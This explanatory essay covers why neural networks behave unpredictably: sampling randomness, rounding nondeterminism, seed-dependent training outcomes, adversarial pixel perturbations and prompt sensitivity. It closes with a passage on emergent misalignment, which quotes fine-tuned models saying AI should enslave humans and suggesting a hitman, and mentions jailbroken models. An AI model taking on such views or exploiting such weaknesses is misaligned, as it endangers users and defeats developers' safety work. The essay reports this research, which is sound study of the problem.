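# The unpredictability of neural networks: what it contributes to innovation and what harm it has done

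## In what senses is a neural network unpredictable?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, adjusts the weights until the program does well on a collection of examples. Neural networks recognise faces, translate documents, steer cars, play board games and write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The engineers who build a network can read every weight but still cannot fully predict what it will do. People call this unpredictability, but the word has several senses, and a network can be unpredictable in one sense but predictable in another.

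### Trained networks and hand-written rules

In a simple network, the input, such as a photograph, is represented as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that just turns negative numbers into zero, and passes the result to the next layer of units. The last layer gives the answer, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. The training procedure compares each answer with the correct one, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times or more.

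A language model is a neural network that produces text. During training, it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in passages of text. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature makes the pick more or less random. After this initial training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good replies to customers. Some models, called agents, also take actions through tools, such as running code or using websites. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) contrasts agents with more passive systems, which supply information and leave any action to the user.

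A spam filter shows how training a neural network differs from ordinary programming. A programmer might write the rule "if the subject line contains the word 'lottery' and the sender is not in the address book, move the message to junk". Anyone who reads the rule can say what will happen to any message. If she instead trains a neural network on a hundred thousand messages that users have already sorted, she chooses the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but not the rule. The code that runs such a filter may be short and readable, but it doesn't contain the rule the network uses to sort messages. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, describe the same contrast between conventional programming, in which programmers spell out the instructions, and machine learning, which fits a mathematical model with many parameters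 to data. Ball, in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, goes further and describes neural networks as grown more than designed.

### Unpredictable to whom?

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. They add that an outcome is predictable only if people could foresee it when they deployed the system, so an engineer's later explanation does not make it predictable.

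Unpredictability is best understood as the failure of a particular observer, with particular information, to foresee what a system will do. A developer who has a chatbot's weights, settings and random seed (the starting number that fixes the random choices) can often reproduce its reply by running the model again, but the user who received the reply cannot. Even the developer can foresee replies only to questions she has thought of running, and nobody can run every question that the public will ask.

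*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this into a formula. In simplified notation, the unpredictability Q of a system is

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,S(\hat{p}, v)\,\right]$$

Here v measures how good an outcome was, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The forecast p̂ gives the probability of each result, S is the penalty for a bad forecast, and E is the average over all cases. F_b is the set of forecasting methods available to an observer with a budget b of data, computing power and time. Q is the average penalty of the best method in that set. A bigger budget or a cleverer method can lower Q without any change to the system.

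More computation can't remove the uncertainty that comes from randomness in a system. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecast is penalized by the squared difference between the predicted probability of heads and the result, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best possible forecast is 0.7, and its average penalty is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. If a system has no randomness, an observer with unlimited resources can in principle reduce the penalty to zero, though *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concedes that finding the perfect forecast would be intractable in practice.

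*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) tries to prove by contradiction that a machine smarter than any human is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict the machine's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the machine, which contradicts the assumption. The argument is narrower than the title suggests, because it covers only machines smarter than every human and only exact prediction of their actions. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts better than chance remain possible. The argument also leaves out an observer who owns a copy of the machine and can run it to find out the next decision, without becoming any smarter. And it does not explain why networks with modest abilities are hard to predict, which is the situation most users face.

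### Four things one might try to predict

The most familiar thing to predict is a single output. Someone who asks a chatbot twice, in the same words, for a dinner menu for six may well get two different menus. Such differences between outputs for the same task are called variability. Predicting the exact words is nearly hopeless, but predicting whether they will be any good is more realistic. *PredictaBoard* (2025) does this with an "assessor", a separate predictor that estimates the probability that a particular model will answer a given question correctly. An assessor might give a model a low probability of getting a long multiplication right without predicting which wrong number it will produce.

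A developer may also be unable to predict which model a training run will produce. If a mail provider trains its spam filter twice on the same messages, changing only the random seed, the starting weights differ, so the finished weights differ too. Both filters might catch the same share of spam, but one might send a school newsletter to junk while the other lets it through.

A model's abilities can also be hard to predict before it is trained. A phone maker planning a larger model for its voice assistant would want to know, before paying for the training, whether the new assistant will be able to make sense of a badly photographed receipt. According to *Keep the Future Human*, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was trained to generate text accurately but developed many capabilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Developers do have some ways to forecast abilities, chiefly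 scaling laws, which extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones.

Finally, it can be hard to predict how a trained model will generalise, that is, how it will behave on inputs that were not in its training data. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of passengers about to set off for the mountains in a self-driving car, in rain and fog, who would like an estimate of whether they will arrive safely. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that such doubts apply to "frozen" systems, whose weights no longer change, as well as to systems that keep learning in use. Image recognition, for instance, can fail on familiar objects under new lighting or against a new background.

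Being able to predict one of these targets does not mean being able to predict the others. A developer can make a chatbot repeat its dinner menu word for word by fixing the seed and the temperature, but she learns nothing from this about how it handles a request from someone with a nut allergy. A company may forecast the average test score of its next model quite closely without knowing which questions the model will get wrong. A claim that neural networks are or are not predictable therefore means little unless we know which target it refers to.

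### The chess engine

Chess programs are the standard example of software whose programmers can foresee the result but not the steps. In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that if a machine could do only exactly as it was told, Deep Blue's programmers would have had to enter a move for every position that might arise. There are far too many positions for that, and even if there weren't, the machine would have played the moves its programmers thought good. They were not world champions, so Kasparov would have beaten it.

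Deep Blue's programmers wrote a procedure for searching through possible continuations and choosing moves that tend to lead to a win. This meant giving up the ability to predict how Deep Blue would respond to a particular attack on its king. They could still be justifiably confident that its moves would steer the game towards positions that count as won. A win was only probable, however, and Deep Blue had lost an earlier match to Kasparov in 1996.

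Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" in such cases. Yudkowsky shows how this differs from chance with a thought experiment. An amateur writes down, for any position, the odds that a champion would play each legal move. A computer then picks its moves at random with those odds. The amateur's forecast of the next move is the same against either opponent, but she should expect to lose to the champion and beat the computer. When the champion plays a move she thought unlikely, there is probably a reason she missed, whereas an unlikely move from the computer is probably a blunder.

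Deep Blue was not a neural network, so a program can be unpredictable to its author without being trained. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of AlphaZero, a later chess and Go program that did use a neural network, could not predict its moves either. Chess is also a favourable case, because the rules define a win and limit the legal moves, and a bad move does no harm outside the game. A person who asks a chatbot about a tenancy dispute has no such clear measure of success. For a system that works across many fields, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, perhaps by flapping its wings, but assures everyone that it is very safe. They think that roughly this kind of guarantee may be the only one available, and that it would have to rest on verifying what the system is trying to do, which was easy with Deep Blue.

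### Randomness, opacity, unreliability and error

Randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for unpredictability. A roulette wheel is random, yet a casino can forecast its yearly takings fairly well. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but randomness was not the reason. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer whom Ball quotes, calls some processes computationally irreducible, meaning that even someone who knows their rules completely can find the result only by working through every step. A fixed program of a few lines can surprise its author in this way. Some networks also carry an internal state from one moment to the next, so the same input can give different outputs at different times without any random draw, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain.

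Opacity means that people cannot understand how a system arrives at its outputs. Fernández Llorca and colleagues treat it as separate from unpredictability, and a system can indeed have either one without the other. A network that reads printed postcodes may be predictable because it is right practically every time, although no one can explain what its weights are doing. Deep Blue was unpredictable even though the people who wrote its search procedure understood it perfectly. Ball's essay somewhat conflates the two properties. Ball argues at length that neural networks may never be fully explainable, then concludes that they may never be perfectly predictable either, which is a further claim that needs its own argument. Ball does concede that diligent engineering might make them "maybe even very predictable".

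Unreliability is how often a system fails, and frequent failures can be completely predictable. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) separate predictability from reliability on this ground in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, a glossary based on a survey of experts. In the formula above, a system that always fails scores zero for unpredictability, as does one that always succeeds. For cases in between, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but differ in how predictable their failures are. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, so a passenger who checks the map or the weather knows when not to travel. Predicting the failures of two others requires both pieces of information. The last two fail in patterns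 that neither piece of information, nor any simple combination of them, captures.

Error is also different from unpredictability, since an unforeseen output may be correct, even brilliant, and an informed observer may have expected a wrong one. If someone asks a chatbot without internet access for this morning's weather, anyone who knows how it works expects a useless or invented answer, but a user who doesn't know may be badly misled. Stadelmann argues more generally, in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, that errors that look nonsensical to people can be predictable if one considers that the model works with probabilities.

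### The two claims

One claim in dispute is that unpredictability helps innovation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues for more predictable systems but accepts that original and unpredictable outputs are one of the reasons for using AI. A firm that orders a marketing speech from a language model hopes to be surprised by the wording, but wants to know beforehand whether the speech will offend anyone and whether it will sell the product. Ball makes a much stronger claim, that intelligent things are inherently unpredictable and need the freedom to be so. Defending either claim requires showing that the surprise itself contributed to a discovery, as opposed to speed, the number of attempts, or the skill of the people who picked out the good results.

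The other claim is that unpredictability has already done harm, because people have relied on outputs whose faults they could not foresee and systems able to act have done damage their makers did not anticipate. Establishing this requires evidence of actual injuries or losses, and some reason to think they happened because the people who could have prevented them could not foresee them. A list of mistakes is not enough, since many mistakes are foreseeable.

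## Why can designers not work out in advance what a network will output?

Some causes of a network's unpredictability are design choices that a designer can reverse. These include the random draw behind a chatbot's wording and, with more effort, the way computers round numbers. Other causes remain after both are removed. Training can produce many different networks from the same data, a small change to an input can reverse the answer, and for a large network nobody has a general method of finding the output that is quicker than running it.

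### The random draw

The last layer of a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every probability positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

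Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top token has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and a higher one shrinks them:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
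| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention "temperature 0" means the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

Small uncertainties add up over a reply. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.95 at every step, the chance that a 100-token reply contained only the most likely tokens would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single unlikely word near the start can change the rest of the text.

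Developers accept this randomness partly because they hope for more varied and inventive text. The unpredictability is shallow, since developers can read the probabilities and anyone with the random seed can repeat the draw. Greedy decoding should remove it entirely.

### Rounding and busy servers

A chatbot can give different replies to the same question even at temperature 0. This happens because computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of an addition can therefore change the result. With three digits, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, takes eight numbers whose true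 sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

Real networks keep more digits, so the discrepancies are usually tiny. But greedy decoding takes the top-scoring token even when its lead is tiny. If two tokens score 5.0001 and 5.0000, a rounding difference can swap their order, and the two replies then continue from different text.

For language models, Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common explanation of why the order of addition changes between two runs of the same question. The explanation is that the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most networks do many calculations at once, and these may finish in any order. The lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. It also notes that the operations needed to produce a reply do not normally depend on which calculation finishes first.

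They attribute the variation in replies to the number of other people using the service. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. An operator with a complete record of the simultaneous requests could in principle reproduce any reply. The user cannot see those requests, so the variation looks random to her.

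To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other eight. The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that each sum runs in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical.

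The fix makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another widely used program for running models has adopted the method. The fix still does not make replies repeatable across different hardware. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the GPUs can change the replies, especially in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The split over Feynman's birthplace was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City, but a rounding difference in an early step of a reasoning model can lead to a different line of argument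 and sometimes a different answer.

### One set of data, many networks

A designer cannot predict before training which network she will get, even if she can make the finished network repeat itself exactly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change during training can produce a different network. They partly trained a network, copied it, slightly altered the copy and trained both to the end, with the same examples in the same order and no other source of randomness. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions, but the same change later in training was not.

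To tell whether two networks had reached different solutions, researchers blended their weights in various proportions. If the blends make many more errors than either original, the two networks do not belong to the same region of good solutions. Networks that had already had a long initial training were more stable by orders of magnitude. Yet for some language models, extra initial training made later fine-tuning less stable, so a designer can't assume that more training will make a network more stable.

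Two networks with different weights may still behave alike, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the difference often shows in use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out test data, meaning examples of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. Which of these networks it returns is more or less arbitrary, because nothing in the data favours any of them.

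They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and this rate is all that a forecaster can learn from the case numbers. Infections grow at 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5). The early case counts are the same, but under the standard equations about 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. A forecaster could not tell which to expect, however carefully they fitted the early data.

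In their main experiment on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was not a useful predictor of how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

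The copies also differed in which images they got wrong. Two copies typically gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of a set showing household objects in unusual positions and settings. The second figure is high partly because the copies were right on only about 26% of those pictures, and two wrong copies can give different wrong answers. Copies of a larger type of network with much more initial training disagreed on 6% and 25% of the two sets, but their accuracy on low-contrast images varied more than that of the ResNet-50 copies.

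Networks meant for clinics varied in a similar way. Ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease performed alike on images from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on images from a new type. Copies of a network that classifies skin conditions also seemed to vary more within particular skin types, but the evidence was weaker, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory. They also made 100 versions of a system that rates how similar two sentences are, all based on BERT, an early language model from Google. The ratings of all 100 agreed about equally well with human ratings. But the versions differed widely in how closely their associations between occupations and gender matched American employment figures, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

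Underspecification is a different problem from misleading data. Some skin-cancer networks have relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. If the marks help to predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, every well-trained copy will tend to use them, so a designer who notices the marks can foresee the failure. With underspecification, she cannot tell which fault her own copy will have, however closely she inspects the data.

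In language models, the seed can determine whether an ability appears at all. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models for research. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, some of the smaller models never learned to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do so, though at different points in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) predicts such a split into successes and failures near the size at which an ability starts to appear.

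Larger models seem to depend less on the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assigned to the next token. Late in training, only the larger models grew more alike again. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a change to the training of a model with 3 billion weights affected every category of practical task in the same direction across three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test varied between slight harm and slight benefit. Most configurations in that study had only one run because of the cost of computing. An experiment with 50 copies of a still larger model would be extremely expensive,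 so there is little direct evidence on how much such models would vary with unusual inputs.

The result of training depends on the examples as well as the seed, and the choice of examples can have unintended effects. One case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a network on a narrow harmful task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated tasks.

### Small changes to the input

Once a network is finished, its inputs can still make its output hard to predict. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Defense Department and its contractors, gives the example of an image classifier that fails after subtle changes to the pixels. It warns more generally that small changes to an input may cause "chaotic changes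 in output".

A simplified network with a single layer shows how this can happen. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "cat". A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each value by 0.004 where the weight is negative and lowers it by 0.004 where the weight is positive. Nobody would see the difference, but every change lowers the score, which falls by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 6. If the values had moved up or down by 0.004 at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have shifted by about 0.015.

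Training calculates how the error would respond to a slight change in each weight. An attacker can do the same calculation for each pixel to find the most damaging direction in which to change an image, even when the network has many layers. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the resulting mistake, since ordinary photographs almost never vary in exactly that direction.

The weak direction can also depend on chance in training. D'Amour and colleagues studied a simplified network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. They proved that they could choose a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled the error of one such network but hardly affected another with different random weights, even though the two did equally well on ordinary data. The designer could not have learned which shift to worry about by studying the data.

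Ordinary users can run into a milder version of this without attacking a chatbot, because people word the same question in different ways. Two questions with the same meaning can reach the network as different lists of numbers. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and analyses it with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in the output as the slope of the function times the change in the input.

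Researchers disagree about how much the wording of instructions matters. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on six sets of questions, using 12 wordings of the instructions for each set and greedy decoding throughout. Under the usual automatic scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small model from Google, on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. Much of this variation came from the scoring, which often marks a correct answer as wrong if it is not in the expected form. When Hua and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

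They conclude that models are steadier than earlier work suggested. They make a good case for average scores, but the answer to a single question can still depend on its wording. Human annotators checked a sample of the answers, and the verdict, right or wrong, was the same under all 12 wordings for only 73% of the questions. On a set of very difficult science questions the share was 52%. Agreement across all 12 is a demanding standard, and on hard questions a small model's scores for the possible answers may be so close that almost any change alters its choice. Even so, for about a quarter of the questions, at least one rewording made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

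Newer measurements of how much rewording a prompt changes a model's output are also mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared four models on original and reworded versions of 262 questions, after discarding rewordings that failed a check for equivalent meaning. It found no statistically reliable shift in how often the models made the type of choice under study. But *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of language models' output, tried five rewordings of its prompt, and one model's average score was 5.16 with the original wording and 7.97 with the highest-scoring rewording.

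Language models that act as judges can themselves be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that their verdicts agreed poorly across rewordings of the judging instructions. Human annotators rated those rewordings 76 out of 100 for equivalence on average, so some may have differed in meaning. The finding is a reason for caution about the method that Hua and colleagues used, though they checked their judge against people and a second model.

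### Too many inputs to test

Because small changes to an input can matter, designers would have to test every possible input, and there are too many to test. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible inputs of just 20 tokens (50,000^20), compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Fernández Llorca and colleagues make the same point about data in general, since the number of examples needed to cover the possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable has ten settings, covering every combination of ten variables takes ten billion tests, compared with ten tests for a single variable.

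Engineers test most machines on far fewer cases than they will meet in use. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that this works only because engineers have a theory of the machine. He imagines a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even after it passes 120 tests, we can't tell whether its next answer will be right, because we don't know how the table was compiled. We trust a pocket calculator because we understand its method, and the tests only confirm that the maker built it properly. Worden argues that a neural network that passes a test "has only passed that test case, and nothing more", because the only theory available for it is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network.

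Designers can still estimate how often a network will fail, even without a theory of how it works. If they test it on 1,000 questions drawn at random from those users really ask, and it fails on none, they can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of such questions. But this limit covers only the average over questions of the same kind, and it no longer applies when the questions change. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 all did equally well on the ordinary test, but that did not show how any of them would handle a pixelated picture. A low average failure rate is also little reassurance if a single failure would be dangerous enough.

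### Two appeals to impossibility

Some writers claim that prediction is impossible in principle, not just impractical because there are too many inputs. Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction, but at most it rules out exact prediction of machines smarter than any human. Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rough rule, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the machine and whoever is trying to predict it. This rule fits ResNet-50 poorly, because its designers are more intelligent than the network but still could not foresee which pixelated pictures a given copy would recognise.

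Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem states that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print "yes". Take any program P that prints nothing, and write a new program that runs P to the end and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

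But Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, including those that may run for ever. It does not rule out proving something about a particular program, and an ordinary neural network is an easy case. An image classifier has a fixed number of layers and always finishes after a known number of steps. A language model with a limit on the length of its input and output has a finite number of possible inputs, and in principle a computer could check them all. So the theorem does not show that the behaviour of such a network is undecidable. The obstacle is that checking all 10^94 inputs would take too much computation. An agent that can store unlimited notes and run without a time limit is closer to the kind of program the theorem covers.

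In networks whose units turn negative sums into zero, a computer can check many inputs at once instead of going through them one by one. Once it is settled which units give zero, the rest of the calculation is a set of simple linear formulas, which the computer can check for a whole region of inputs. But 300 such units can have up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, far too many to check individually. Verification programs can rule out many combinations together, which makes proofs about small networks feasible, but modern language models are vastly larger.

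Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which Yampolskiy also cites, is closer to the designers' situation, because it describes processes whose outcome can be computed but only by running every step. Yampolskiy gives no proof that trained networks are irreducible, however. He also reports that the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and found that some irreducible ones become predictable if one follows only the large-scale pattern. Similarly, a designer may be able to forecast something general about a network's behaviour but have no quicker way to get the exact words of a reply than to run the network.

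### Looking inside the network

Worden maintains that no future engineer or superintelligence could build a workable theory of a large network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, are trying to build such theories, at least for parts of networks. If they can replace thousands of weights with a short description of what those weights do together, the list of weights is not the only theory available.

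The study of Pythia by Baherwani and colleagues contains an example. These models have components called attention heads, which control how much each earlier token in the text contributes to predicting the next one. The researchers compared a model's last saved version that could not yet continue a repeating sequence with its first that could. In the earlier version, the heads they examined spread their attention almost evenly over the text. In the later one, some heads concentrated on the token just before the current one, and others on the token to copy. Together, these two patterns are enough to continue the sequence, by finding where the current number appeared before and repeating whatever came next.

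To test whether the attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers ran the earlier version but made the 16 heads with the largest effect use the later version's patterns. They left all the weights unchanged. The earlier version recovered most of the missing performance. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, and it explains the ability in a way a person can follow.

These findings are only a partial answer to Worden. The largest model studied has 410 million weights, a small fraction of the number in the models behind commercial chatbots, and the tasks were simple. Baherwani and colleagues also found the patterns by examining models that had already acquired the ability, so no one could have used their explanation to predict which of the small models would fail to learn it, or when the others would succeed.

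An explanation of one network may help researchers explain the next. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed four small language models as they were trained with different seeds and found a very similar large-scale structure in all of them, though some stages of development differed for reasons it did not establish. If every seed produced a completely different internal arrangement, researchers would have to explain each new network from scratch.

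Understanding why a network is unpredictable sometimes lets researchers remove the uncertainty. In a further experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial puzzle in which each digit of the answer depends on three digits of the input. The networks normally made no progress for long stretches, then suddenly learned one part of the rule. The timing and order of these jumps varied with the seed. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right digits from the start, the networks learned the puzzle smoothly and almost at once. The researchers could do this because they had written the puzzle and knew which digits mattered. They point out that ordinary language has no single correct pattern to supply.

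## Why does training produce behaviour nobody asked for?

Training corrects a network's answers to the training examples but leaves open how it will respond to other inputs. The random seed may determine that response, as it did with D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50. But training can also produce the same unwanted behaviour repeatedly, and in language models that behaviour can be much broader than anything in the examples.

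### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the reply contained code with a security hole and no warning about it. The code in one reply copied a file as requested, but then changed its permissions so that anyone on the computer could alter it.

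On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did. The researchers expected this, but they were surprised by the model's answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. When they asked for its thoughts about AI, it replied that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. Researchers call such answers misaligned, meaning they conflict with human values.

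To measure the effect, Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open-ended questions many times at temperature 1. According to the paper's supplement, GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and again for agreement with human values. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% does not measure how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

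Models trained in a similar way on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. The security holes were not enough either. When the researchers kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for the holes, for instance to study them in a computer security class, most of the misalignment disappeared.

The researchers also compared the insecure-code models with "jailbroken" ones, which had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests using other researchers' methods. The jailbroken models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave harmful answers to harmless questions. So the effect is not just a loss of the model's safety training.

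Betley and colleagues suggest that the behaviour comes from the intention the examples imply. Someone who slips a security hole into a beginner's program is acting maliciously, unlike someone who supplies one for a class. A referee objected in the paper's published peer review that mentioning a class might simply be a strong harmless cue that outweighs the effect of the code. The control can't separate these explanations, because rewriting the request changes both the implied intention and the wording.

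### How general is the effect?

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers. Its continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the sequences without the instruction. That copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training data. Other researchers have produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

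The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model. Training on insecure code had almost no effect on some weaker models, but GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about half the time. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had received only its initial training, so it does not depend on the later training that makes a model helpful and polite. However, that model answered every question in code, which made it hard to separate general misalignment from the insecure code it had learned to write.

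Later studies differ on how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found it in all four of its models with each of three sets of bad advice, even in one whose initial training the researchers had designed to encourage good behaviour. The two studies tested different models, so both results may be right.

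Researchers also disagree about how well stopping training early prevents misalignment. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, a model began to write insecure code before the misalignment appeared, but its coding performance kept improving afterwards, so they doubted that stopping early would be a simple fix. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping early prevented misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

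Some apparent findings come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then retrained it on sound advice. About 40 sound examples seemed to correct it, and further training on risky advice no longer had much effect. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could make the retrained model misaligned again.

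The effect has also appeared where nobody was trying to produce it. Owain Evans, who supervised the *Nature* study, gave an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps some versions for internal use that answer even dangerous requests, to measure what a model without safeguards could do. According to Evans, these versions turned out to be somewhat misaligned. He thinks that training a model to help with all sorts of bad activities probably gave it a somewhat bad disposition in general.

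### Did experts see it coming?

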